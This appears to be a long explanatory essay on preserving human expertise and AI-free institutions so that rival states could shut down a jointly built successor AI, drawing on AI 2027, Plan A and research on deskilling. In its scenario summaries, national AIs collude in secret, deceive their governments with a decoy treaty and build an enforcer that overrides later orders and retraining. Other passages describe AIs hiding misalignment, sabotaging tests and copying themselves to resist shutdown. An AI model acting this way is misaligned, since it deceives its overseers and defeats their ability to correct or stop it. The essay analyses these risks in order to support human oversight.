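# Keeping human expertise and AI-free institutions after a handover to a shared successor AI

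## What is a handover to a shared successor AI, and what would a shutdown take away?

A shared successor AI is a single AI system that rival states design jointly and trust to carry out a settlement between them. It replaces the national AI systems each state ran before. In a handover, the successor takes over decisions and routine work that people or those national systems used to handle. No such system exists. The idea comes mostly from scenario writing, a kind of forecasting that describes a possible future step by step so that readers can see gaps in the reasoning.

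The states that built the successor might one day want to undo the handover if they came to suspect that the AI was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims other than those its designers and users intended. They would then have to consider a shutdown, which means stopping the AI everywhere, either for days or permanently. Its work would stop too, unless someone could take it over.

### Why rivals might build one system together

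*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose group, the AI Futures Project, makes forecasts about AI. The story has two endings, and the shared successor appears in the "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain backtracks to make its AI safer and loses its lead.

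By December 2027 in that ending, diplomats could do nothing, go to war, halt AI development, merge the research into one international project, or set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Doing nothing means racing, and the side that expects to lose a race has a reason to attack early. China faces a fivefold American advantage in computing power and considers war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. A halt is the easiest option to verify, since inspectors need only confirm that the chips are off. But both countries would have to idle a huge amount of hardware, and each would assume that the other had hidden some. In the long run, a halt would favour whichever side is better at smuggling and spying. Monitoring devices on the chips could solve much of this problem, but neither government believes that the devices can guarantee the other's honesty, so they do nothing.

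A jointly designed AI is attractive because it changes what each government has to trust. Under a ban, each must trust the other to keep complying, even under a new leader. If both run their economies and armies on a system whose first task is to uphold the treaty, a leader who wants to break it has to defeat that system at home. In *AI 2027*, once a large majority of chips on both sides run the treaty-keeping AI, attacking the other country would first require winning a civil war.

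In July 2028 the two national AIs, not their governments, design this system. Both are by then superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly admits to its American counterpart, Safer-4, that it is misaligned and willing to betray China. The two agree on a private division of resources in space and on a decoy treaty for the public. A new AI, Consensus-1, is to enforce both, and this purpose overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it. The two AIs also plan chips that can run only Consensus-1, and the United States and China begin replacing their old chips and AIs at the same pace, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. Safer-4 reports the whole bargain to the White House, while Beijing hears only the decoy version.

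The national AIs are supposed to disappear, but in the story they remain active. In October 2028, while the replacement is under way, copies of Safer-4 are managing the job losses from inside the American government. In 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's effort to suppress protests, a coup follows, and the party's leaders conclude that DeepCent-2 betrayed them.

Consensus-1 enforces a treaty, and the deal does not have it collect taxes or run hospitals. The broader handover extends the scenario only slightly, because if the new chips run only the new AI and the old chips are removed, the new AI has to take over whatever work AI was doing. A reader commenting on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario, describes its Consensus-1 as ruling the Earth and enforcing property rules with robotic police. The chip design also means that a state that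 switched Consensus-1 off could not go back to its former national AI by loading it onto the same machines.

The authors present this ending as a forecast. They think it rests on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, and they write that it "does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for".

### Plan A, and what it can reverse

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published the plan it favours, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is primarily a recommendation. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the two governments' intervention, the AI Futures Project puts its arrival in 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single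 year".

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains how the plan would work. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, contributed some of the plan's writing but speaks only for himself. Under the plan, the two countries trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them into data centres that each other's auditors can inspect. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as able as the best human experts, keep those AIs under guard, and set them to work on alignment. Then, perhaps around 2040 and only if everyone is very sure of the result, the states hand over the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders keep the "policy layer" of day-to-day decisions. An AI controls the nuclear missiles, and it refuses if someone attempts a coup and orders a launch for no reason.

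He justifies going that far by arguing that the dangers left by then (cheating, the collapse of the deal, nuclear war) come from people, and that AIs known to be aligned could prevent them. This argument works only if the AIs are known to be aligned. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that the authors seem careful to avoid calling the handover wise. The handover is also to many AIs, which different countries and companies may have given different values, so it only partly resembles Consensus-1.

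Reversibility is one of Plan A's four principles. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo worries that computing power will pile up during the slowdown. If the deal then failed, the racers would start again with ten or even a hundred times the hardware and go faster than if they had never paused. He therefore wants the two sides to destroy any data centre built after the deal if the deal breaks down, which would return them roughly to where they stood before. The scenario's name for the resulting standoff is "mutually assured compute destruction".

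This makes it possible to reverse the build-up of chips, but it does much less to restore human expertise. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the same scenario, economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and the nations cap it at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and people live well on a citizens' dividend. Blowing up a data centre in 2037 might restore the computing balance of 2029, but the dispatchers and tax inspectors of 2029 will have spent years doing something else, and nobody will have trained their replacements. Kokotajlo, one of the plan's advocates, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A.

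### Planned, sudden and disputed shutdowns

How much a shutdown would hurt depends a good deal on how it came about.

In a planned shutdown, the parties agree on a date and an order of steps, perhaps because they want to inspect the successor or replace it. They might reverse the chip replacement in *AI 2027*, with both sides shutting down a few data centres at a time, at the same pace, over several months. Agencies could use that time to recruit and practise. The successor could also write instructions for the people taking over its work, which would be very useful if they trusted it but of little use if it was being shut down out of suspicion.

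A sudden shutdown happens within hours. People may order one because they have found evidence of misalignment and are afraid to wait. Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez a reason to expect this, which is that a very capable AI that understands its own situation may conceal its misalignment until it no longer needs to. If so, there will be little or no warning. Mutually assured compute destruction could also cause a sudden shutdown, because a state loses its AI when a rival destroys its data centres, whatever anyone thinks about alignment.

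The third kind is disputed. One state wants to stop the successor and the other refuses, or they cannot agree on whether anything is wrong. *AI 2027* gives a good small-scale example. In June 2028, American diplomats tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Chinese leaders suspect a ruse, but on their own machines they run a set of tests that Safer-4 designed. The tests find nothing wrong. The Americans then ask whether DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, and the discussion makes no progress.

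A shared successor would make such a quarrel harder to settle, since each state could suspect the other of timing its call for a shutdown to suit itself. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan covers the visibility of computing power and the destruction standoff in detail but contains no real procedures for making decisions. These procedures would matter most in a disputed shutdown. A state that stopped alone would have to manage without AI while a rival still had it, which is harder than managing without AI when everyone has stopped.

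### Labour, knowledge and coordination

A shutdown would most obviously take away the AI's labour. Output that doubles every year for five years ends at 32 times its starting level, so a state that lost its AI and fell back to that level would produce about 3% of what it had produced the week before. In the American case, people lived on the starting level of output, which was that of a rich country with working hospitals and full shops. The main problem is that the capacity to produce even that much may no longer exist. With 8% of people in jobs, most of those who would have to staff the hospitals have not worked for years, and the youngest have never worked.

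A shutdown can also leave workers in place who don't know what to do. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by May 2028 AIs watch each factory worker through cameras and tell them exactly how to install every piece of equipment. If the AIs were switched off, the workers would have no instructions. Part of this loss is deskilling, where a person or a profession loses a skill because a machine does the work. Another part is skill that humans never had. AIs tutor OpenBrain's technical staff at their screens, but maddeningly slowly, and the research moves further and further beyond human understanding. Retired engineers could teach a new generation how a power station of 2025 worked, but they could not explain one that no person designed.

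Coordination is easier to overlook because it is no single person's job. In the same factories, AIs are on the phone to every supplier and potential supplier, tracking each part that production needs or might need. Without that, even competent warehouse staff could be left not knowing where to send the next lorry. In a sudden shutdown, coordination would probably fail first, within hours, whereas a gap in knowledge may stay hidden until something breaks.

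Shutting down a shared successor would remove more than economic coordination. The successor also keeps the peace between the states, so treaty enforcement would lapse just when each government was weakest and least able to see what the other was doing. If the successor held the sovereignty layer too, somebody would have to decide that same day who now controlled the missiles.

### The non-AI reserve

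A non-AI reserve is the stock of people, records, equipment, legal powers and procedures that lets a state function without AI. It includes legal powers because a trained official is no use if the law recognises only the successor's decisions. Ordinary computers can be part of the reserve. For example, it can include a payroll program that follows fixed rules, but not one that the successor rewrites every week, since nobody could vouch for that program after a shutdown.

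A spare AI is a different kind of backup from human expertise and AI-free institutions. A state might keep its last national system in storage or run a second AI alongside the successor. There is a fair case for this, since the spare could take over much of the labour and coordination within hours, at little cost. If the fault was specific to the successor, an older and weaker system that people understood might be safe enough. Plan A uses a related idea, in which AIs from different companies and countries monitor one another.

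The case for a spare AI is weaker if the states shut the successor down because they had learned that their alignment tests do not work. A spare that passed the same tests would then be under the same suspicion. The human researchers in *AI 2027* have a similar worry about Safer-4, because AIs wrote most of its safety case and most of the tests. Restarting the national systems would also revive the rivalry that the successor was meant to end. A spare AI would therefore be a good backup in a breakdown but may not help with misalignment. The non-AI reserve is for misalignment, because a state that could not do without AI could hardly risk shutting the successor down.

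Governments in late 2026 are a long way from needing a planned reserve of human expertise. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes more than 106,000 survey responses from American public employees who were about to take a training course. Just over half had never used generative AI, and 19% of those non-users were unsure whether their employer allowed it. People who enrol in a course are not a random sample, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that much of this reserve still exists, unplanned, in officials who do the work themselves.

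Even so, American agencies appear to be moving toward using AI with less oversight. In July, Newhouse (2026) reported concern in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. In August, the federal personnel agency advised that AI tools that help evaluate job applicants probably do not need stricter risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). In October, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that after staff cuts the department could not continue to keep a person in the loop, as quoted by Will (2026) in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

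## Why would a state want to be able to live without the successor?

The main argument for a non-AI reserve is that without one, a government might never switch the successor off, even if it had the legal power and engineers who knew how. Officials who suspect that the successor is misaligned must weigh the danger of leaving it on against the harm of stopping it. If stopping it would close hospitals and leave wages unpaid, they will wait for stronger evidence, and they may never get it if the successor can hide its misalignment. A reserve reduces the harm of stopping, so officials could act on weaker evidence and therefore sooner.

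### Powers that nobody can afford to use

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes organisations that keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but find it increasingly hard to intervene because they have no workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki think that independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested changeover procedures would make it easier to stop using the system. They reason from general principles rather than from cases.

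Dependence can also affect people's judgement. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies accident analysis methods to AI, lists among its control failures controllers who can see that they should take a system offline but are unwilling to do it. Essential services may rely on the system, or powerful people may have invested in it. Decision-makers who have staked their reputations on an AI may also be slow to admit that it has gone wrong. A reserve would help where essential services rely on the system, but it would do little to sway a minister whose career depends on the handover.

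Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. Ideally, Barnett would reduce the disruption by letting people keep using existing AI systems while governments stop the development of new ones. This would not work for a shutdown of the successor, because the existing system is the one under suspicion.

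Evidence from present-day AI supports this argument only indirectly. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify incidents of AI harm from a public database, and found that in about 80% of 1,213 incidents nobody stopped the system. In 632 of them, a stop was possible but either legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126) was missing. The study did not find that people who had the power to stop a system held back because stopping would be too disruptive. That is unsurprising, since a company can withdraw a chatbot without closing a hospital. The argument for a reserve is a prediction about what happens once AI does far more of the work.

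A reserve also has to work in practice to make any difference. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for companies that rely on AI, counts a manual fallback only if its staff are still competent to work without the AI and practise often enough. It calls the fallback "fictional" if the old manual process has deteriorated, even if the company's risk register lists it. A state with a fictional reserve might be worse off than one with none, because it could order a shutdown in the false belief that it would cope.

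### The shutdown threshold

A little arithmetic shows how much a reserve could change the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the successor is misaligned, as officials judge it. Let *L* be the loss if a misaligned successor keeps running, and *C* the cost of a shutdown. Leaving the successor on carries an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Shutting it down costs *C* whether or not the suspicion was right. Stopping therefore pays when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

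*p* > *C*/*L*.

The ratio *C*/*L* is the shutdown threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 100 and *C* is 40. The threshold is then 0.4, so a government that puts the chance of misalignment at one in four should leave the successor running. If a reserve cuts *C* to 10, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the same government, with the same evidence, should switch the successor off.

| Probability of misalignment | Best choice without a reserve (*C* = 40) | Best choice with a reserve (*C* = 10) | Saving |
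|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Leave on, expected loss 5 | Leave on, expected loss 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Leave on, expected loss 25 | Shut down, cost 10 | 15 |
| 0.50 | Shut down, cost 40 | Shut down, cost 10 | 30 |

The saving doesn't include the yearly cost of the reserve, which the state pays even if it never needs it. The reserve saves nothing when suspicion is slight, and when suspicion is strong it only makes a shutdown that would happen anyway less painful. Between 0.1 and 0.4, it changes whether the state shuts the successor down, and the state could be stuck in that range for a long time. The dispute over DeepCent-2 in *AI 2027* stalls in this way because the tests give neither side much reason to change its opinion.

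A reserve reduces only part of the cost *C*. It can reduce hardship, such as untreated patients and undelivered food, but it cannot replace the wealth that the successor would have gone on producing. *C* can therefore fall from 40 to 10 only if hardship makes up at least 30 of the 40. This is plausible for a shutdown of a few weeks, but in a permanent one the lost wealth would be a much larger share of the cost, so the reserve would change the threshold less.

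If *L* is human extinction and *C* is modest, *C*/*L* is close to zero with or without a reserve, so on paper any serious suspicion justifies a shutdown. But a shutdown without any preparation could itself kill a great many people, so *C* might not be negligible. The officials who had to sign the order would also be comparing a disaster they could predict for the same week with one that some of their advisers did not believe in. A reserve makes a frightened cabinet more likely to order a shutdown when the comparison of *C* and *L* justifies one.

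### How far a country would fall

*C* would also grow as the economy came to depend on the successor. Plan A allows output to double at most once a year. At that rate, the old level of output would be 12.5% of the new one after three years and about 3% after five. Unless *L* grows as quickly as *C*, the threshold rises with each year of growth, and a government would need more evidence to justify stopping.

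A reserve is meant to keep a country from falling below its old level of output, which is the real danger, even though it could not replace the 97% of output added since. Suppose output was 1 before the boom and 32 after it. Without the successor, a country with a good reserve might drop to 1, while a country that had dismantled everything might drop to 0.3. These are 3.1% and 0.9% of the peak, which look almost the same on a chart. But people in the first country would live roughly as they did before the boom, while people in the second would have less than a third as much and might not have running water.

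In one scenario in Perez's *The Law of Stop*, a misaligned agent that allocates a country's electricity diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. The plants take several days to restart after the agent is halted, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. Perez considers this plausible because a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026.

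Perez would therefore legally require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service level during an AI-related interruption. This level would be far below normal service but enough, for example, to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. Perez would also have the supervising authority keep its own plan for acting without the systems it may have to order stopped.

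### Bargaining power over the settlement

A state that could manage without the successor would also have more say over the terms for continuing the arrangement. This argument would hold even if everyone were sure that the successor was working as intended.

Suppose that a settlement is worth 60 a year to two states together, and that each would have 10 a year if it collapsed. The settlement adds 40, and if they split that evenly, each gets 30 in total. Now suppose that one state has built a good reserve and would have 30 on its own, while the other has kept no reserve and would have nothing. The settlement now adds only 30, and an even split of that leaves the prepared state with 45 and the unprepared one with 15. The even split is an assumption, but the prepared state would have a stronger bargaining position without it, because the side that loses less from a breakdown can hold out longer.

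Airlines offer a partial parallel. Perez notes that they do not build their aircraft but do keep maintenance organisations, engineering departments and flight-data monitoring, which let them press manufacturers with some independence. Companies that deploy AI lack this independence because they cannot inspect the model and must rely on the provider's account of it. A state whose own engineers still understood its power grid could at least tell when the successor was running the grid badly.

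The bargaining argument is weaker if a state would have to leave alone. If its rival kept the successor, the departing state would be poorer and militarily exposed, so its threat to leave would not frighten anyone. The threat is much more effective if either state can stop the successor for both. In *AI 2027*, the treaty's purpose overrides any later order to Consensus-1, so a believable threat to switch it off might be a government's only remaining way to renegotiate.

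Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that favours a global halt to frontier AI, have proposed a related tactic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest that the United States could halt AI development at home first, to buy time for negotiations and give "a clear and costly signal" that it took the danger seriously. MIRI's *Summary* describes such a pause as leverage for a later global one. Barnett and Scher have in mind a country that leads in AI, which would be in a stronger position than a partner in a shared system. A reserve would let a state keep up a pause for longer, but it would also weaken the signal, since other governments would find the pause convincing partly because it harmed the state that made it.

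A more awkward objection is that rivals would want a shared successor because neither side could easily leave it. If both governments prepare a way to leave, some of the old mistrust returns. The best reply is that a reserve lets a state stop using AI but wouldn't let it win a war. A country running on paper records and retired engineers would be poorly placed to launch a surprise attack. The objection would be much stronger against a state that kept a spare AI in storage.

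### Institutions that still need people

A third argument concerns how a state treats its own citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they need them. States tax people's work and fill their armies and offices with people who can refuse orders. The paper draws on Tilly (1990), who argued that this reliance helped make states more inclusive and responsive. A state that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights.

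Kulveit and colleagues point to the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and so depends less on its citizens. It can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and people who pay no tax take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could put every state in this position by producing the revenue, doing the administrative work and staffing the security forces. Elections might continue but matter less and less. A state that had to keep human officials, engineers and soldiers in case it needed them one day would still have some reason to look after them.

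It is doubtful that a reserve could deliver much of this. In a country where AI produced most of the wealth, the state would pay the reserve's wages out of AI revenue, so the staff would depend on the state far more than the state depended on them. The great majority of citizens would not be in the reserve. A soldier or judge can restrain a government only by holding a post where refusal matters, and people who train on standby do not hold such posts because they never decide anything.

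This argument supports keeping people in working jobs, which goes well beyond a reserve and costs more. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that policies like this, which limit the use of AI, often sacrifice value, and that the more value they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get round them. Of the three arguments, this one gives the weakest support for a reserve, although it may be a good reason not to hand over so much in the first place.

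### If the successor cannot be switched off

The arithmetic so far holds only if a shutdown works. A capable misaligned system might prevent a shutdown, or act before anyone thought of ordering one. Barnett warns that future AI systems may be able to copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Even extreme measures, such as disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, might then fail. A state also could not prove to another that it had deleted every copy of a model, because ordinary training already spreads copies across many chips.

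To include the chance of failure in the threshold, let *s* be the probability that a shutdown succeeds, and assume that a failed attempt costs *C* and leaves the original loss unchanged. Stopping now is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/(*sL*). If *s* is one half, the threshold in the earlier example doubles, to 0.8 without a reserve and 0.2 with one. If *s* falls to 0.4, a state without a reserve has no reason to try, even if it is certain that the successor is misaligned. With a reserve, the same is true only once *s* falls to 0.1. A reserve can therefore justify attempting a shutdown that will probably fail, but not one that is almost certain to fail. The assumption about failed attempts is optimistic, because a system that survived one might do more damage afterwards.

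*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "bounded" loss of control, in which people can contain the AI, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, in which the harm is total and permanent, as in human extinction. A reserve is useful only in the bounded case. It makes the order to stop the AI easier to give, and it provides people who can run the country while the damage is repaired.

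Nobody knows how likely the bounded case is, but there is some reason to think it is not negligible, because an AI can go wrong without plotting to escape. Perez reviews experiments in which models have sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but notes that the situations were stylised and that resistance was much less common in realistic tests. The more common failure in those tests was drift, in which an agent takes one sensible-looking step after another until it has done something it should not have. A successor that had drifted might do great harm and still stop when told to. However, evidence from today's models is a weak guide to a superintelligent one, and a system planning to resist would have every reason to look like one that had merely drifted.

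### Mistaken and insincere shutdowns

A reserve also reduces the harm done by a mistaken shutdown. If a government shuts the successor down whenever it puts the probability of misalignment at 0.2, and its estimates are good, four out of five shutdowns will stop a successor that was working properly. With a reserve this is still a sound policy, because five shutdowns would cause losses of 50 and avert one loss of 100. Without the reserve they would cause losses of 200. But four needless shutdowns would be very hard to defend in public, and after the second or third a government might be unwilling to order one that was needed. Barnett and Scher face the same trade-off in designing an "Off Switch", their term for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI worldwide. False alarms could be damaging, while pressing the switch too late could be fatal.

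Perez uses escalator stop buttons as a small example of the problem. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. In Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, people walked past a man caught in a station escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing a marked stop button, and he later died. The local transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator caught another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Making a system easy to stop invites misuse, but people may still fail to stop it when they need to if nobody has prepared them.

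Insincere shutdowns are a more serious danger between rivals. If a worldwide shutdown would harm one state by 10 units and its rival by 40, the better-prepared state could invent a suspicion to trigger one and gain 30 units relative to its rival. Governments can also stop an AI in good faith on grounds that others dispute. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic argued that the flaw behind the order was narrow and already known. Full access returned on 1 July.

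Perez proposes that an emergency order give its reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary, and set out the conditions for restarting. Perez also proposes a prompt review for those affected. Most of this would carry over to a shared successor, but automatic expiry is risky because it would turn a possibly misaligned system back on if the two states were still arguing when the time ran out. Requiring both states' consent to restart would be safer, though a state that had raised a false alarm could then block it. Reserves of similar quality on both sides would weaken the motive for a false alarm, since neither state would gain much advantage from one.

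### Spending the money on trust instead

Many people would rather spend the money on making the successor trustworthy. Alignment research lowers *p* and a reserve lowers *C*, so their effects on the expected loss can be compared. If *p* is 0.05, a reserve saves nothing, while research that halves *p* cuts the expected loss from 5 to 2.5. If *p* is 0.3, the same research cuts the expected loss from 30 to 15, but a reserve cuts it to 10 because the state can then shut the successor down with less harm. The money is therefore better spent on research when the successor is already fairly safe and on a reserve when there are serious doubts about it.

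However, a state may not know which situation it is in. Research lowers the true risk, but it lowers officials' estimate of the risk only if they trust the tests, and they are most likely to shut the successor down when they have stopped trusting them. Stix and colleagues add that solving the alignment problem would still leave what they call pure malfunctions, which nobody can rule out in advance. Even a perfectly loyal successor with a serious fault would have to be switched off for repair.

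Making the successor trustworthy could also leave people less able to do without it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people become most vulnerable in the long run when AI is perfectly reliable, because they never have occasion to practise. In the model, skills also return far more slowly than they disappear. These predictions still need testing against real workforces. If they are even roughly right, making the successor more reliable would strengthen the case for scheduled drills without it.

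## How fast do unused skills fade, and can they be rebuilt?

Unused skills fade at very different speeds. Airline pilots who have relied on autopilot for years can still fly by hand fairly well, but many of them make serious mistakes when they have to keep track of where the aircraft is. One group of experienced doctors seemed to get worse at spotting growths within three months of starting to use AI, while another group showed no lasting change. Nobody has measured how well a whole profession keeps its skills after leaving its work to a machine for ten or twenty years, so any estimate for a country living under a successor AI has to extrapolate far beyond the periods studied.

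### Which skills go first

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and removed their automation piece by piece (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). The pilots flew a lot, averaging 623 hours in the previous year, but they had spent most of their careers supervising computers that did much of the flying.

The pilots still flew well by hand. With both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to move the controls) off, they missed 7 of 48 speed targets and 5 of 48 altitude targets on the way to the airport, compared with 4 and 1 on autopilot. Yet only 2 of the 16 said they practised this way even sometimes. They had more trouble when part of the automation stayed on. While climbing away from an abandoned landing, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand with the automatic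 throttle on, but only 2 of 32 when they controlled everything themselves.

Navigation was much worse. The researchers had the pilots fly without the computer that stores the route and moves between waypoints. All of them had once learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 found the beacon without trouble, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But 7 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, 6 then flew the wrong heading, and 3 descended below the minimum safe height. Only one pilot made none of these mistakes. The others had a chart of the correct procedure in front of them, but didn't check it often enough to know what came next.

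The researchers also switched off the system that warns of faulty instruments, without telling the pilots, and then introduced faults. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but 12 of 16 still followed a faulty altimeter more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of 16 slowed until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off four times or more. Pilots who had practised with puzzling readings at their airline did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

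Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots before automation, so they could not measure how much anyone had declined. But the difference between the pilots' manual and mental skills fits an older experiment that they describe. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing their position and doing mental arithmetic.

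If manual skills also outlast mental ones outside the cockpit, that is bad news for a state that hands over its administration. Running a power grid or a benefits office is much more like navigating than steering, so the successor would mostly have taken over work that depends on the skills people lose sooner without practice.

### What people forget after a year or two away

The pilots in that experiment had never stopped flying. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a 2024 paper for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues studied pilots who had. They recruited 24 airline pilots: eight who were current, eight who had last flown the aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight who had been away from it for 12 to 24 months. Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, with pauses for the researchers to ask what the pilot was thinking.

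Pilots who had been away still knew the principles of flight, the normal shape of a climb or descent, and the terrain around airports they had used often, but they had forgotten details of the automation. They often knew what information they wanted but could not find the right page in the flight computer, and those away longest were more likely to switch on the wrong autopilot mode. When air traffic control asked for a faster climb, pilots who had been away took 5 to 8 seconds longer to act. Eleven of them came back five months later. Five agreed to the same request, and three of those five got the required rate of climb wrong.

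It is encouraging that people kept the principles, because a manual can supply the details. But a manual helps less when time is short, and the pilots away longest had trouble even with checklists they knew. The pilots who had been away did remember more as the session went on, even though they were only flying the scenarios and nobody was teaching them. This suggests that people who once did a job well can regain some of the skill quickly, at least after two years away.

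Half of the 24 pilots programmed a holding pattern incorrectly, and current pilots were as likely to do so as the others, so time away did not explain every error. Lubold and colleagues suspect that routine can also weaken knowledge, because people who always do a task the same way no longer have to recall the reasons behind it. The researchers acknowledge that some of the differences between groups could be due to chance, since each group had eight pilots.

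People are also poor judges of how much skill they have lost. One pilot from the group that had been away longest admitted having "the comfort and confidence but not the performance". In a survey of 126 private pilots described by General Aviation News (2026), 89% believed they flew enough to be safe. Most thought 36 to 50 hours a year was sufficient, although earlier research had found that pilots needed 51 to maintain their skill in slow flight. If a government asked its retired grid operators whether they could still do the job, their answers would probably be too optimistic.

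### Does AI make experienced people worse?

The most widely cited evidence that AI itself causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Researchers judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so it is surprising that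 their detection rate fell by a fifth so quickly.

The fall in detection has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were busier and saw a different set of patients. Detection also fell most at the clinic that had started with the highest rate, which would be expected if that rate had been partly luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

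Even with the AI switched on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found alone a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had got worse and the AI made up only part of the difference. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the apparent deskilling was not real. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for everything that changes when a clinic starts clearing its waiting list.

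A Norwegian trial then found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

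| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors barely changed. The inexperienced ones improved while they had the AI but ended up about where they had started, after adjusting for differences between patients. Their result is less certain because some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after clinics adopted it.

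The two trials may both be right, because the Polish doctors were working without AI on some days while still using it on others, and the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. People might pay less attention when they are used to having help, and start concentrating again once they know it is gone. If so, a shutdown would reverse this kind of deskilling without retraining. But AI had not improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

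The medical evidence for deskilling is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. None of this research covers doctors who have stopped examining patients altogether, as they would after a full handover.

### People who never learn the skill

Someone who starts work after the handover will lack the experience that a doctor with 28 years of practice can draw on, and the evidence of harm to learners is more worrying than the evidence of harm to experienced workers.

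Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students unrestricted use of GPT-4, a language model, while they practised for an exam. *The enrichment paradox* reports that after four 90-minute sessions, these students scored 17% lower than a control group on the exam, which they took without the model. Another group practised with a version set up as a tutor, which gave hints but not answers, and their scores did not suffer. The first group had let the model do the work they were supposed to learn from, rather than forgotten anything they already knew.

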